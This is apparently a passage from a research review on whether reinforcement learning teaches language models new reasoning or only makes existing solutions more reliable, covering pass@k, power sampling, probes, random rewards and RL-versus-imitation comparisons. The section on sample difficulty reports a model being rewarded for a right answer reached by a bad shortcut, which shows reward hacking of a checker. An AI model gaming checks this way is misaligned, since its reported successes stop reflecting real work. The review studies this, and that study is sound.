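When k is very large, a model can also score well by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 12% chance of finding the right one in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. With 8,192 attempts it would almost certainly solve all 30 problems, which is better than the scores Wu and colleagues report on AIME 2024 at the same k: 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for the first version of ProRL.

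A difference of three problems on such a test is weak evidence about mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues also found that some RL-trained models gave less varied final answers, even as their choice of individual tokens became more varied. A model that gives fewer different final answers makes fewer lucky guesses, so some of the problems it seems to have lost the ability to solve may be ones it only guessed correctly before training.

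To check whether the models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and reached the answer through correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on 5 of 6 problems, after they set aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model on 4 of 6.

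So guessing probably doesn't explain why base models catch up at moderate values of k, although the AIME check covered very few problems. Yue and colleagues report the same crossing on code, which is stronger evidence because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks cause the opposite problem, because a large gain in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently. It completes the task once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

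Judged by pass@k, this task would seem far beyond the base model even with 16,384 attempts, although the model gets each step right one time in ten. RL couldn't have started on the full task either, because the model would never have reached a first success. Training could have started on two-step tasks, which the base model completes once in a hundred attempts, and moved on to longer ones as the steps became reliable.

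Whether the trained model has then learned a new strategy depends on what "new" means. The title of the ProRL paper claims that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries", and a task that goes from never solved to often solved fits that description. Steven Byrnes is concerned with where the capability came from, and in that sense the strategy is not new, because the base model already had all the steps and RL made them reliable enough to combine.

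Both descriptions fit the numbers, but researchers can check individual steps, for example by giving the base model the first ten correct steps and sampling the eleventh many times. If it succeeds one time in ten, RL has mainly improved reliability. If it almost never succeeds at some step, the case that training added something is much stronger. The calculation also limits what the crossing curves can show, because a base model that catches up on short maths problems may never catch up on a task with hundreds of steps.

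The same ambiguity affects evidence from *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a text is to a model, token by token. Yue and colleagues found that, by this measure, the trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's output distribution. But at a perplexity of 1.4, a typical token has a probability of about 0.7, so a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴⁶. The idea behind that solution is far more likely, because many differently worded solutions share it, but perplexity doesn't measure how much more likely.

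### Problems gained and lost in the 2026 studies

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for gains that the average score does not show. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems and sampled 256 answers per test problem at several points during training. On three benchmarks not used in training, the base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these. By the end it solved only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

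Chance accounts for some of the gains. If a problem's true success rate hasn't changed and two sets of 256 samples contain one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to be in either set. Five correct answers would all be in the later set only 3% of the time. Of the 70 early gains, 43 had a single correct answer and 3 had five or more. At the end of training, 3 gains had at least five correct answers, but the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least that many times. The losses are therefore well established, but only a few of the gains are.

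Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to *overtraining*. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise that score, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. On the two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

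If this is right, training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed should raise pass@256, and on the harder benchmarks it did raise it above the base model's. These problems had no successes to reinforce, so training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. A refined method, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On three of them it was ahead by 0.4 points or less, so it mainly prevented losses. On AIME 2025 it solved 19 of 30 problems, compared with the base model's 16, under a scoring rule that accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was right.

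Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report much larger gains. They sorted training problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed every attempt at a problem, and after training the model could solve the problem in 226 of them.

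This result doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the method adds demonstrations on exactly the problems where the model has no successes of its own. It may show that a few demonstrations can give RL something to reinforce, but the comparison with ordinary RL changes both the demonstrations and the choice of training problems, so it can't separate their effects. The counts of unsolved problems are also uncertain. For one of the Qwen models, the count is 86, but the published pass@256 scores imply 53. A model that DeepSeek built for long reasoning solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them in 256 attempts, but it may have failed because of answer format or length rather than mathematics.

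Two smaller studies have conflicting results. Verma ran RL on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and tested it on 30 maths problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, and the ten problems that the base model hadn't solved stayed unsolved. Verma concluded that RL "sharpens" what the model can already do and doesn't expand it, and cancelled a longer run. The fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem, 19 solved instead of 20, and the lack of gains on the ten unsolved problems isn't decisive either. Even if RL made 14% of unsolved problems solvable, as it did by the end of Chen and colleagues' run, a sample of ten would show no gains about one time in five. Verma calls the result decisive only for this set-up and notes that ProRL's recipe hasn't been tested in it.

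Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo 2 1B through its RL stage on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 test appears to have used 128 problems, which makes the increase three problems. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, partly because their measurements of its internal states hardly changed. But the earliest version they tested had already been through 200 steps of RL, so the comparison can't show what the model could do before RL.

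| Study | Model | Attempts per problem | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ProRL, second version | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 | 175 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, end of training | 256 | 38 | 152 |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models, with teacher solutions | 256 | 226 | 38 |
| Verma | Qwen3-14B | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo 2 1B, from step 200 | 256 | Net gain of 3 | – |

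The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the two large studies without teacher solutions, the model began solving some problems after RL but stopped solving several times as many. Cai and colleagues added outside solutions, and the last two studies are too small to show whether gains outnumber losses. The number of gains also depends on the length of training, as Chen and colleagues found nearly twice as many after two passes as after twenty. Easy benchmarks hide both gains and losses. If a base model already solves 95% of the problems, few are left to gain, and it solves most of that 95% too often to lose them.

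### The same question for human preferences

These studies all concern RLVR, so they don't directly show what RLHF adds. Pass@k requires a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and developers use RLHF largely for qualities that no program can check. Researchers could test an RLHF model on maths problems, but a drop in pass@k at large k might only reflect the loss of variety that RLHF tends to cause.

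A closer equivalent is to draw k answers from the model before RLHF, have a trusted judge pick the best one, and compare it with the trained model's answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made a similar comparison between PPO and best-of-n sampling, and sampling from the unchanged model also recovered most of the benefit there. But they used a proxy reward model to choose the best answer, not a trusted judge.

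### How to run and read the test

1. Save the model immediately before the RL stage. Give both models the same prompts and enough room to finish, and accept correct answers in any reasonable format.
2. Use several hundred problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as programs with thorough tests. With 30 problems, a single one moves the score by 3.3 points.
3. Sample without top-p truncation, and repeat the test at more than one temperature. Draw more samples than the largest k, and report the success rate that zero successes would still allow.
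4. Sample the base model a second time. Some problems it failed the first time will now be solved, and their number shows how many gains to expect from chance alone.
5. Count gained and lost problems separately, along with the number of correct answers behind each. Do this at several points during training.
6. Read the solutions to the gained problems. For long ones, start the base model partway through and measure how often it takes the next step.

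| Result | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| The trained model leads at k = 1 and the base model draws level | RL made solutions within reach more reliable |
| The base model overtakes | RL lost more problems than it gained, and the separate counts show whether it gained any |
| The trained model leads at every k, but the base model's curve is still rising | Undecided until someone draws more samples |
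| The trained model often solves problems the base model never solves, and the base model manages each step when started partway | RL made a long chain of familiar steps reliable |
| The same, but the base model almost never takes one of the steps | The best evidence this test can give for a new solution |

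## Testing with controlled tasks and changes to the base model

Sampling can show that a base model almost never takes a step that the RL-trained model takes routinely, but not whether the step is new to the base model, because hardly anyone knows what the pretraining data contained. A base model that fails a problem 256 times may have been trained on a dozen worked solutions to similar problems, and one that succeeds may have memorized the answer. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) attribute much of the disagreement about whether RL extends a model's abilities to this uncertainty.

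Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by designing tasks for which they know what the model was trained on, by testing whether RL's gains can be had without RL, by measuring the model's internal states, and by replacing the reward with noise.

These studies use "new" in at least three senses. In the earlier example of summing 1 to 100, suppose a model can add and multiply but has never paired the first number in a list with the last. If training teaches it to do so, it has learned a new *step*. If it already pairs numbers in other tasks and can multiply, but has never done one after the other, training can teach it a new *combination*. If it already uses the whole pairing trick once in a hundred attempts, training can only teach it a *better choice* among things it already does.

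### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for new combinations. They wrote 25 functions that rearrange, filter or otherwise change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. It saw each definition and wrote out worked examples, and Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the correct ones with the definitions removed, so the model had to remember what func_16 does. They then split the functions into two groups. The second stage of training used one group, and the tests used the other. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after three versions of the second stage:

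| Second stage | One function | Two nested | Three nested | Four nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| RL on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)) | – | 64 | 27 | about 15 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

The first row suggests that RL does more than make single steps more reliable. If a model gets one function right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. Before RL on pairs, this model solved under a quarter of the pairs and almost no triples, so it had trouble combining functions. RL on pairs reduced that trouble, and the improvement extended to triples, which the training did not include. Errors such as ignoring the nesting became much rarer, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes within a single function.

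The skill also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. After RL on nested string functions, a model that had learned Countdown's basic moves solved 35% of three-level Countdown problems without training on any multi-level ones.

But only the functions were new to Llama. Its pretraining data are as unknown as any other model's, but they surely include a lot of code with nested calls. Llama also solved about 5% of triples before the RL stage. RL probably taught it to apply a familiar idea to functions it knew only by name. That fits Yuan and colleagues' definition of a new skill as a strategy for combining existing abilities to solve problems that were out of reach. The filtered fine-tuning may also have been at a disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues describe it as both offline and iterative, so it probably drew fresh samples at most once per round. In earlier experiments, filtered fine-tuning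 did worse when it sampled rarely.

### Pretraining from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue removed the doubt about pretraining by doing it themselves. They pretrained models with only 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems about things like zoo animals and schools. A program sets the number of arithmetic operations in each problem. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

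Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL raised first-attempt accuracy on these problems but never raised pass@128, whatever problems it trained on. The base model could sometimes solve longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, within 128 attempts. RL on those problems raised pass@128 both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were much too hard.

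This explains why studies on familiar maths benchmarks find no gain at large k while studies on invented tasks do. It's weaker evidence for a new way of reasoning, because more reliable steps alone could produce such a gain, as with the 20-step task. On a problem with 18 operations, raising the success rate per operation from 60% to 75% lifts pass@128 from about 1% to 52%.

In a second experiment, RL could transfer a model's skill from one setting (A) to another (B) only if the model had first learned a little about B through imitation in pretraining. Pretraining included problems of every length in A but only the simplest, two-operation problems in B, and the experiment varied how much of the data came from B. When B made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the skill, even though half of the RL problems were set in B. With 1%, RL succeeded even on B problems with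 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

They also tried *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and RL that continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of problems near the limit of the model's ability. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Many commercial models go through such a stage, so some of the improvement attributed to RL may depend on the mid-training data.

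The best evidence for something like a new step comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Because they knew the rules, they could check every rewrite the model made. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

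RL also changed the rewrites themselves. For example, if one rule turns AB into C and another turns CD into E, the pretrained model needs two moves to reduce ABD to E. According to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, RL produced single moves that replace such a chain and others that apply two unrelated rules at once, and the model reused them across problems. Filtered fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid, and its early progress levelled off. One can call the merged moves new steps, since the model now does in one move what took several after pretraining, or new combinations, since each combines old rules. They emerged only if pretraining had taught the model to organize the rules into procedures, and having seen each rule wasn't enough.

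### When RL doesn't teach combination

Several studies have found that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests, models trained with RL on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same difficulty with combining skills, and also reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

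Combined training problems help on ordinary maths as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to RL training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46.4% to 73.7%. Both figures are for models trained with RL, so the difference shows the effect of the added pairs, not of RL itself.

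*Select and Improve* (2026) directly contradicts Yuan and colleagues. Its models learned to evaluate and invert functions in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and were then trained with RL on chains of three to five such problems. RL greatly improved performance on these longer chains if the supervised examples had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement if they hadn't, although the model had all the separate skills.

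Both studies mean the same thing by "new", so their results conflict. The difficulty of the RL problems may explain why. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model sometimes solved. But a model that can't yet chain two problems will almost never solve three to five in a row, so RL has almost no successes to reinforce. Running RL on two-part chains in the finite-field setting, without supervised examples of them, would test this explanation.

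Some new combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. RL-trained models could use tree shapes that hadn't occurred in training, and they could handle more numbers. They learned balanced shapes such as (9 − 7) × (5 + 2) first and remained unreliable on expressions nested deeply on the right, such as 9 − (7 − (5 − 2)), a difference that pass@k alone would not have shown.

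### Sharpening without training

If RL only makes good answers that the base model already knows more frequent, one might get the same benefit by sampling the base model differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed *power sampling*, which raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

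Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with token X 60% of the time and token Y 40% of the time. X leads to ten equally likely answers, each with a probability of 6%, and Y leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. With α = 4, sampling at the equivalent low temperature weights X by 0.6⁴ and Y by 0.4⁴, so it picks X 84% of the time. Power sampling weights whole answers instead, by 0.06⁴ for each X answer and 0.4⁴ for the Y answer, so it picks the Y answer 99.5% of the time. As *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains, power sampling prefers tokens that lead to a few likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

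The denominator is a sum over all possible answers, which is too many to compute. Karan and Du therefore repeatedly rewrite parts of an answer and accept or reject each change based on how likely the new version is. This is slow, but a later method in *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

Karan and Du report that power sampling, with no training or reward, achieves first-attempt accuracy "on par with" RL's and sometimes better. RL would add little beyond sharpening if that held generally, but power sampling can only favour answers that are already likely under the model. In the three-answer example with α = 4, answer A rises from 90% to 99.99%, while answer C, the pairing trick, falls from one attempt in a hundred to one in about 66 million. RL instead makes C more likely, because C earns the highest reward. Power sampling can match RL only on problems where the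 model's most likely answer is already right.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with RL on harder problems, using Karan and Du's settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain for three base models. On problems from AIME, the American competition, it did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. It also ended without a final answer more often than ordinary sampling did (22.4% against 12.2%) and got stuck repeating itself more often.

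These results conflict with Karan and Du's claim of parity, although both studies find that power sampling helps on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens and caution that their result applies to that set-up. The comparison also depends on how strong the RL model is.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed a pretrained model's weights without using gradients. They made many copies of the model, added different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and tested each one on a small set of problems with known answers. They then kept the best copies and combined their answers by voting. This improved accuracy on specific tasks, which they took as a sign that models specialized for those tasks are common near the pretrained weights.

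*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that most of the gain came from producing varied answers and voting on them. It added the noise to the model's logits instead of its weights. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all the weights. For strong base models, ordinary sampling at a well-chosen temperature, followed by a majority vote, did as well as altering the weights.

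That makes it a poor model of what RL does. A vote compares many answers, whereas an RL-trained model gets only one when accuracy is measured on the first attempt. In the three-answer example, a vote among the base model's answers would choose A every time. The method also needs feedback, because choosing the best copies requires known answers, much as RL requires a checker.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

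Zhang, Lu and colleagues then asked where in an answer RL's gain arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which nearly doubled its first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Next they gave the base and RL models the same unfinished answer at every step. If the two models had the same most likely next token, the researchers sampled the next token from the base model as usual. Otherwise, they used the RL model's token.

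The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but borrowing those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Some cheaper changes to the base model did much less:

| How the answer was written | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, plus the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
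| RL model | 19.3% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% |

The RL model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and copying just the first word recovered 35% of the gain. Its frequent use of "Wait" looks like a habit of checking its work, but inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's accuracy, presumably because it interrupts reasoning that was going well. So the RL model has learned something about when to pause, along with many other things. Three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

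These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent is roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer. These tokens influence everything the base model writes after them. The mixed answers were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture also solved more problems (67.5%) than the RL model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), which had caught up with the RL model, as it usually does over many attempts. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, and its lead over the base model just misses significance. So even though the RL model alone scores no better than the base model over many attempts, its choices can still help on problems it has stopped solving when a less narrow model writes the rest of the answer.

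Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that RL created reasoning the base model lacked. The recovery rate doesn't rule this out either, because it ignores how unlikely each borrowed token was under the base model. Borrowing a token the base model ranked second only improves the choice among its top candidates, but a token it would never have written might be part of a new reasoning step.

### Looking inside the model

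In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. They identified directions in the base model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of reasoning, such as going back to check an earlier step. The base model then wrote the text, while the reasoning model determined when to push that activity and in which direction.

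By their measure, this recovered roughly 76% of performance for models trained with RL and far less for models that had learned by imitating a stronger reasoner. They conclude that RL mostly teaches rules for using mechanisms the base model already has. Such learning is "new" in the sense that the model makes better choices, which agrees with the token replacement results. The trained model still supplies the timing in this experiment, so the base model isn't reasoning unaided. New steps could also account for some of the performance that the reconstruction misses.

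*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked such changes during training. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Training on easy problems strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic calculation, and suppressed those linked to deliberation. Training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features linked to both calculation and multi-step reasoning, and improved accuracy the most.

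Very hard problems were risky because the few rewarded answers were sometimes right for bad reasons. For one geometry problem, the model wrote "40" without using the given angles, and the checker rewarded it. RL can therefore reinforce a shortcut as easily as a good strategy. The study applied the same set of features to every stage of training, so it is better at detecting that existing features became more active than at finding new ones.

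In a narrower test on OLMo 2 1B, Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect the mistakes from the model's internal states. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random faulty case above a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. For this kind of mistake, the score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 training stages they examined. A separate probe, trained to tell early stages from late ones, scored 0.93 at the token that gives the final answer but close to 0.5 on the reasoning before it.

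The claim in the paper's title that RL sharpens "the pencil, not the mind" goes well beyond this evidence. The probes show that the model's internal record of an arithmetic error hardly changed between step 200 and step 2,600 of RL. But a model could learn a new way to plan a solution without getting any better at noticing that 7 + 5 isn't 15. First-attempt accuracy also rose only slightly over the same period, so there was little improvement to explain.

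### Rewards from a coin toss

If RL teaches a model something, the results should depend on the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

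PPO-style clipping can make random rewards change a model's behaviour. Without clipping, the updates would cancel out on average, because the rewards are unrelated to the answers. With the usual limit of 20%, the update stops encouraging a token once its probability has grown by a fifth. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because it would need a probability of 108%. High rewards given by chance can therefore strengthen common tokens more freely than rare ones, and the model does more of what it usually does. Shao and colleagues argue that for Qwen2.5-Math this means reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on maths problems.

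*Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. The other explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards whatever their family, and that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

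*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that memorized test answers are not a sufficient general explanation. It reports training a version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction didn't have this effect, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. This conflicts with the earlier finding that OLMo 2 and Llama gain little, though the studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the models.

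A model can't learn a new method of solving problems from gibberish and random rewards, so the improvement must come from doing more reliably what it could already do, perhaps including following the instruction to show its reasoning. Correct rewards may still teach more, since even on Qwen2.5-Math they produced a gain nearly 8 points larger than random rewards did. But the improvement from random rewards casts doubt on how much of any large gain from RL reflects learning from the reward. Xiong and colleagues, for example, got their large gains with the same Qwen model, and a run with random rewards would show how much of those gains depended on checking the answers.

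### Which tests could have found a new step

The claims that RL "teaches new skills" and that it "only sharpens" existing ones mostly rely on different senses of "new". Most of these experiments could not have detected a new step even if RL had produced one.

| Test | Sense of "new" it bears on | Could it reveal a new step? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested string functions | Combination | No, the model learned every function beforehand |
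| Word problems with more operations | Combination, or more reliable steps | No, pretraining included every operation |
| Symbol rewriting | Combination that becomes a single step | Yes, by comparison with the known rules |
| Power sampling | Better choice | No, it only reweights existing answers |
| Token replacement | Better choice | Only with the base model's probability for each borrowed token |
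| Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model | Better choice | Only indirectly, through the performance it fails to recover |
| Probes for planted mistakes | None directly | No, they detect arithmetic slips |
| Random rewards | Better choice | No, the reward carries no information about what works |

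## Comparing reinforcement learning and imitation on the same task

Sampling a model before and after RL can show what RL changed, but not whether imitation would have done as well. Testing that requires training the same model both ways on the same task.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same starting model, the same prompts, and equal amounts of computation and human work. This is hard to arrange because a demonstration contains a whole solution, while a score gives little information about how to improve but can favour an answer better than anything a demonstrator wrote. In RL, the model also has to generate every answer it learns from, so training usually needs far more computation per answer.

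In most published comparisons, the RL run starts from the finished imitation model and receives extra feedback. These comparisons measure what RL and that feedback together add to imitation, rather than how RL compares with imitation.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. SFT trained models to reproduce those summaries. RLHF then trained the SFT model further, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries by paid labellers.

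Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the original writers'. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those from an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. A model that imitated the writers exactly would be preferred about 50% of the time, so the SFT model did slightly worse than the writers it learned from and the RLHF model did better.

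The RLHF models learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. The extra length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The Reddit-trained models also summarized news articles, which neither had practised. Labellers rated the results from 1 to 7:

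| Source of the news summary | Average quality | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 4.41 | 127 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7B | 5.25 | 175 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 5.40 | 300 |
| The news site's own highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

A model trained with RLHF on Reddit posts summarized news articles nearly as well as a model trained by imitation on news, and its summaries were much shorter. But copying an article's first three sentences beat every model in the table, partly because labellers gave longer summaries credit for covering more.

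Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons used for RL, while the SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair baseline would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which they considered prohibitively expensive. The 18-point gap therefore reflects both RL and the labellers' careful, paid judgement.

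Their test of best-of-n sampling suggests that the judgement mattered a great deal. At the same average reward, labellers found the selected SFT summaries about as good as the RL model's. RL's advantage was that, after training, it needed only one attempt per summary.

### InstructGPT and its SFT baseline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made the same kind of comparison for general instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time.

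InstructGPT started from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and then also learned from labellers' rankings. For the largest models, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the RL model took 60, about twelve times as much (pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640). Nobody knows how well an SFT model would have done with as much computation as the RL model and as many hours of human work, all spent on writing example answers.

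The SFT baseline wasn't pure imitation either, because Ouyang and colleagues chose its final version by reward model score. They trained it for 16 passes through the data. Its predictions of unseen demonstrations showed overfitting after one pass, but further passes improved human ratings.

The choice of demonstrations made about as much difference as RLHF did. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT baseline 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. Since the baseline would score 50% against itself, switching to the public data lowered the preference rate by 20 to 23 points, while RLHF raised it by 23. A comparison of RL with imitation can therefore depend heavily on which demonstrations are used.

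### New prompts and less varied answers

In *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalized better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data but produced less varied outputs.

Better generalization is plausible because a reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has answered or labelled, as was the case for all of InstructGPT's RL prompts. This helps only if the scores remain accurate on new cases, and to some extent they do. On news summaries, the larger reward model from the Reddit experiment agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training.

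Ouyang and colleagues' examples of InstructGPT itself generalizing are weaker evidence. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more writing prompts. But they chose such prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 rather than with a model trained only with SFT, so SFT alone might have been enough to produce it.

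The loss of variety fits other findings. Chaudhari and colleagues describe low-entropy output as characteristic of RLHF models and add that the models' probabilities may no longer be well calibrated, so answers given a 70% probability may not be right 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues used a program as the judge and saw success over many attempts fall while first-attempt accuracy barely changed.

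How much this matters depends on which answers disappear and what the model is used for. Losing B, the faulty shortcut, would do no harm, but losing C would. About 11% of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT asked for brainstorming, where a user wants several different ideas rather than the best one repeated.

### Card games and street navigation

The best-known claim about generalization comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another.

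In the card game, the player combines four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, a two and two aces worth 1 each, (10 + 1 + 1) × 2 works under the training rule. Under the test rule the queen is worth 12, so the player needs a different solution, such as 12 × 2 × 1 × 1. The other task was to navigate streets from images. Training used absolute directions such as north and east, and the test used left and right.

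What the model learned with RL carried over to the new rules, but what it learned with SFT did not. The difference was extreme in navigation. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that accuracy under the new directions rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

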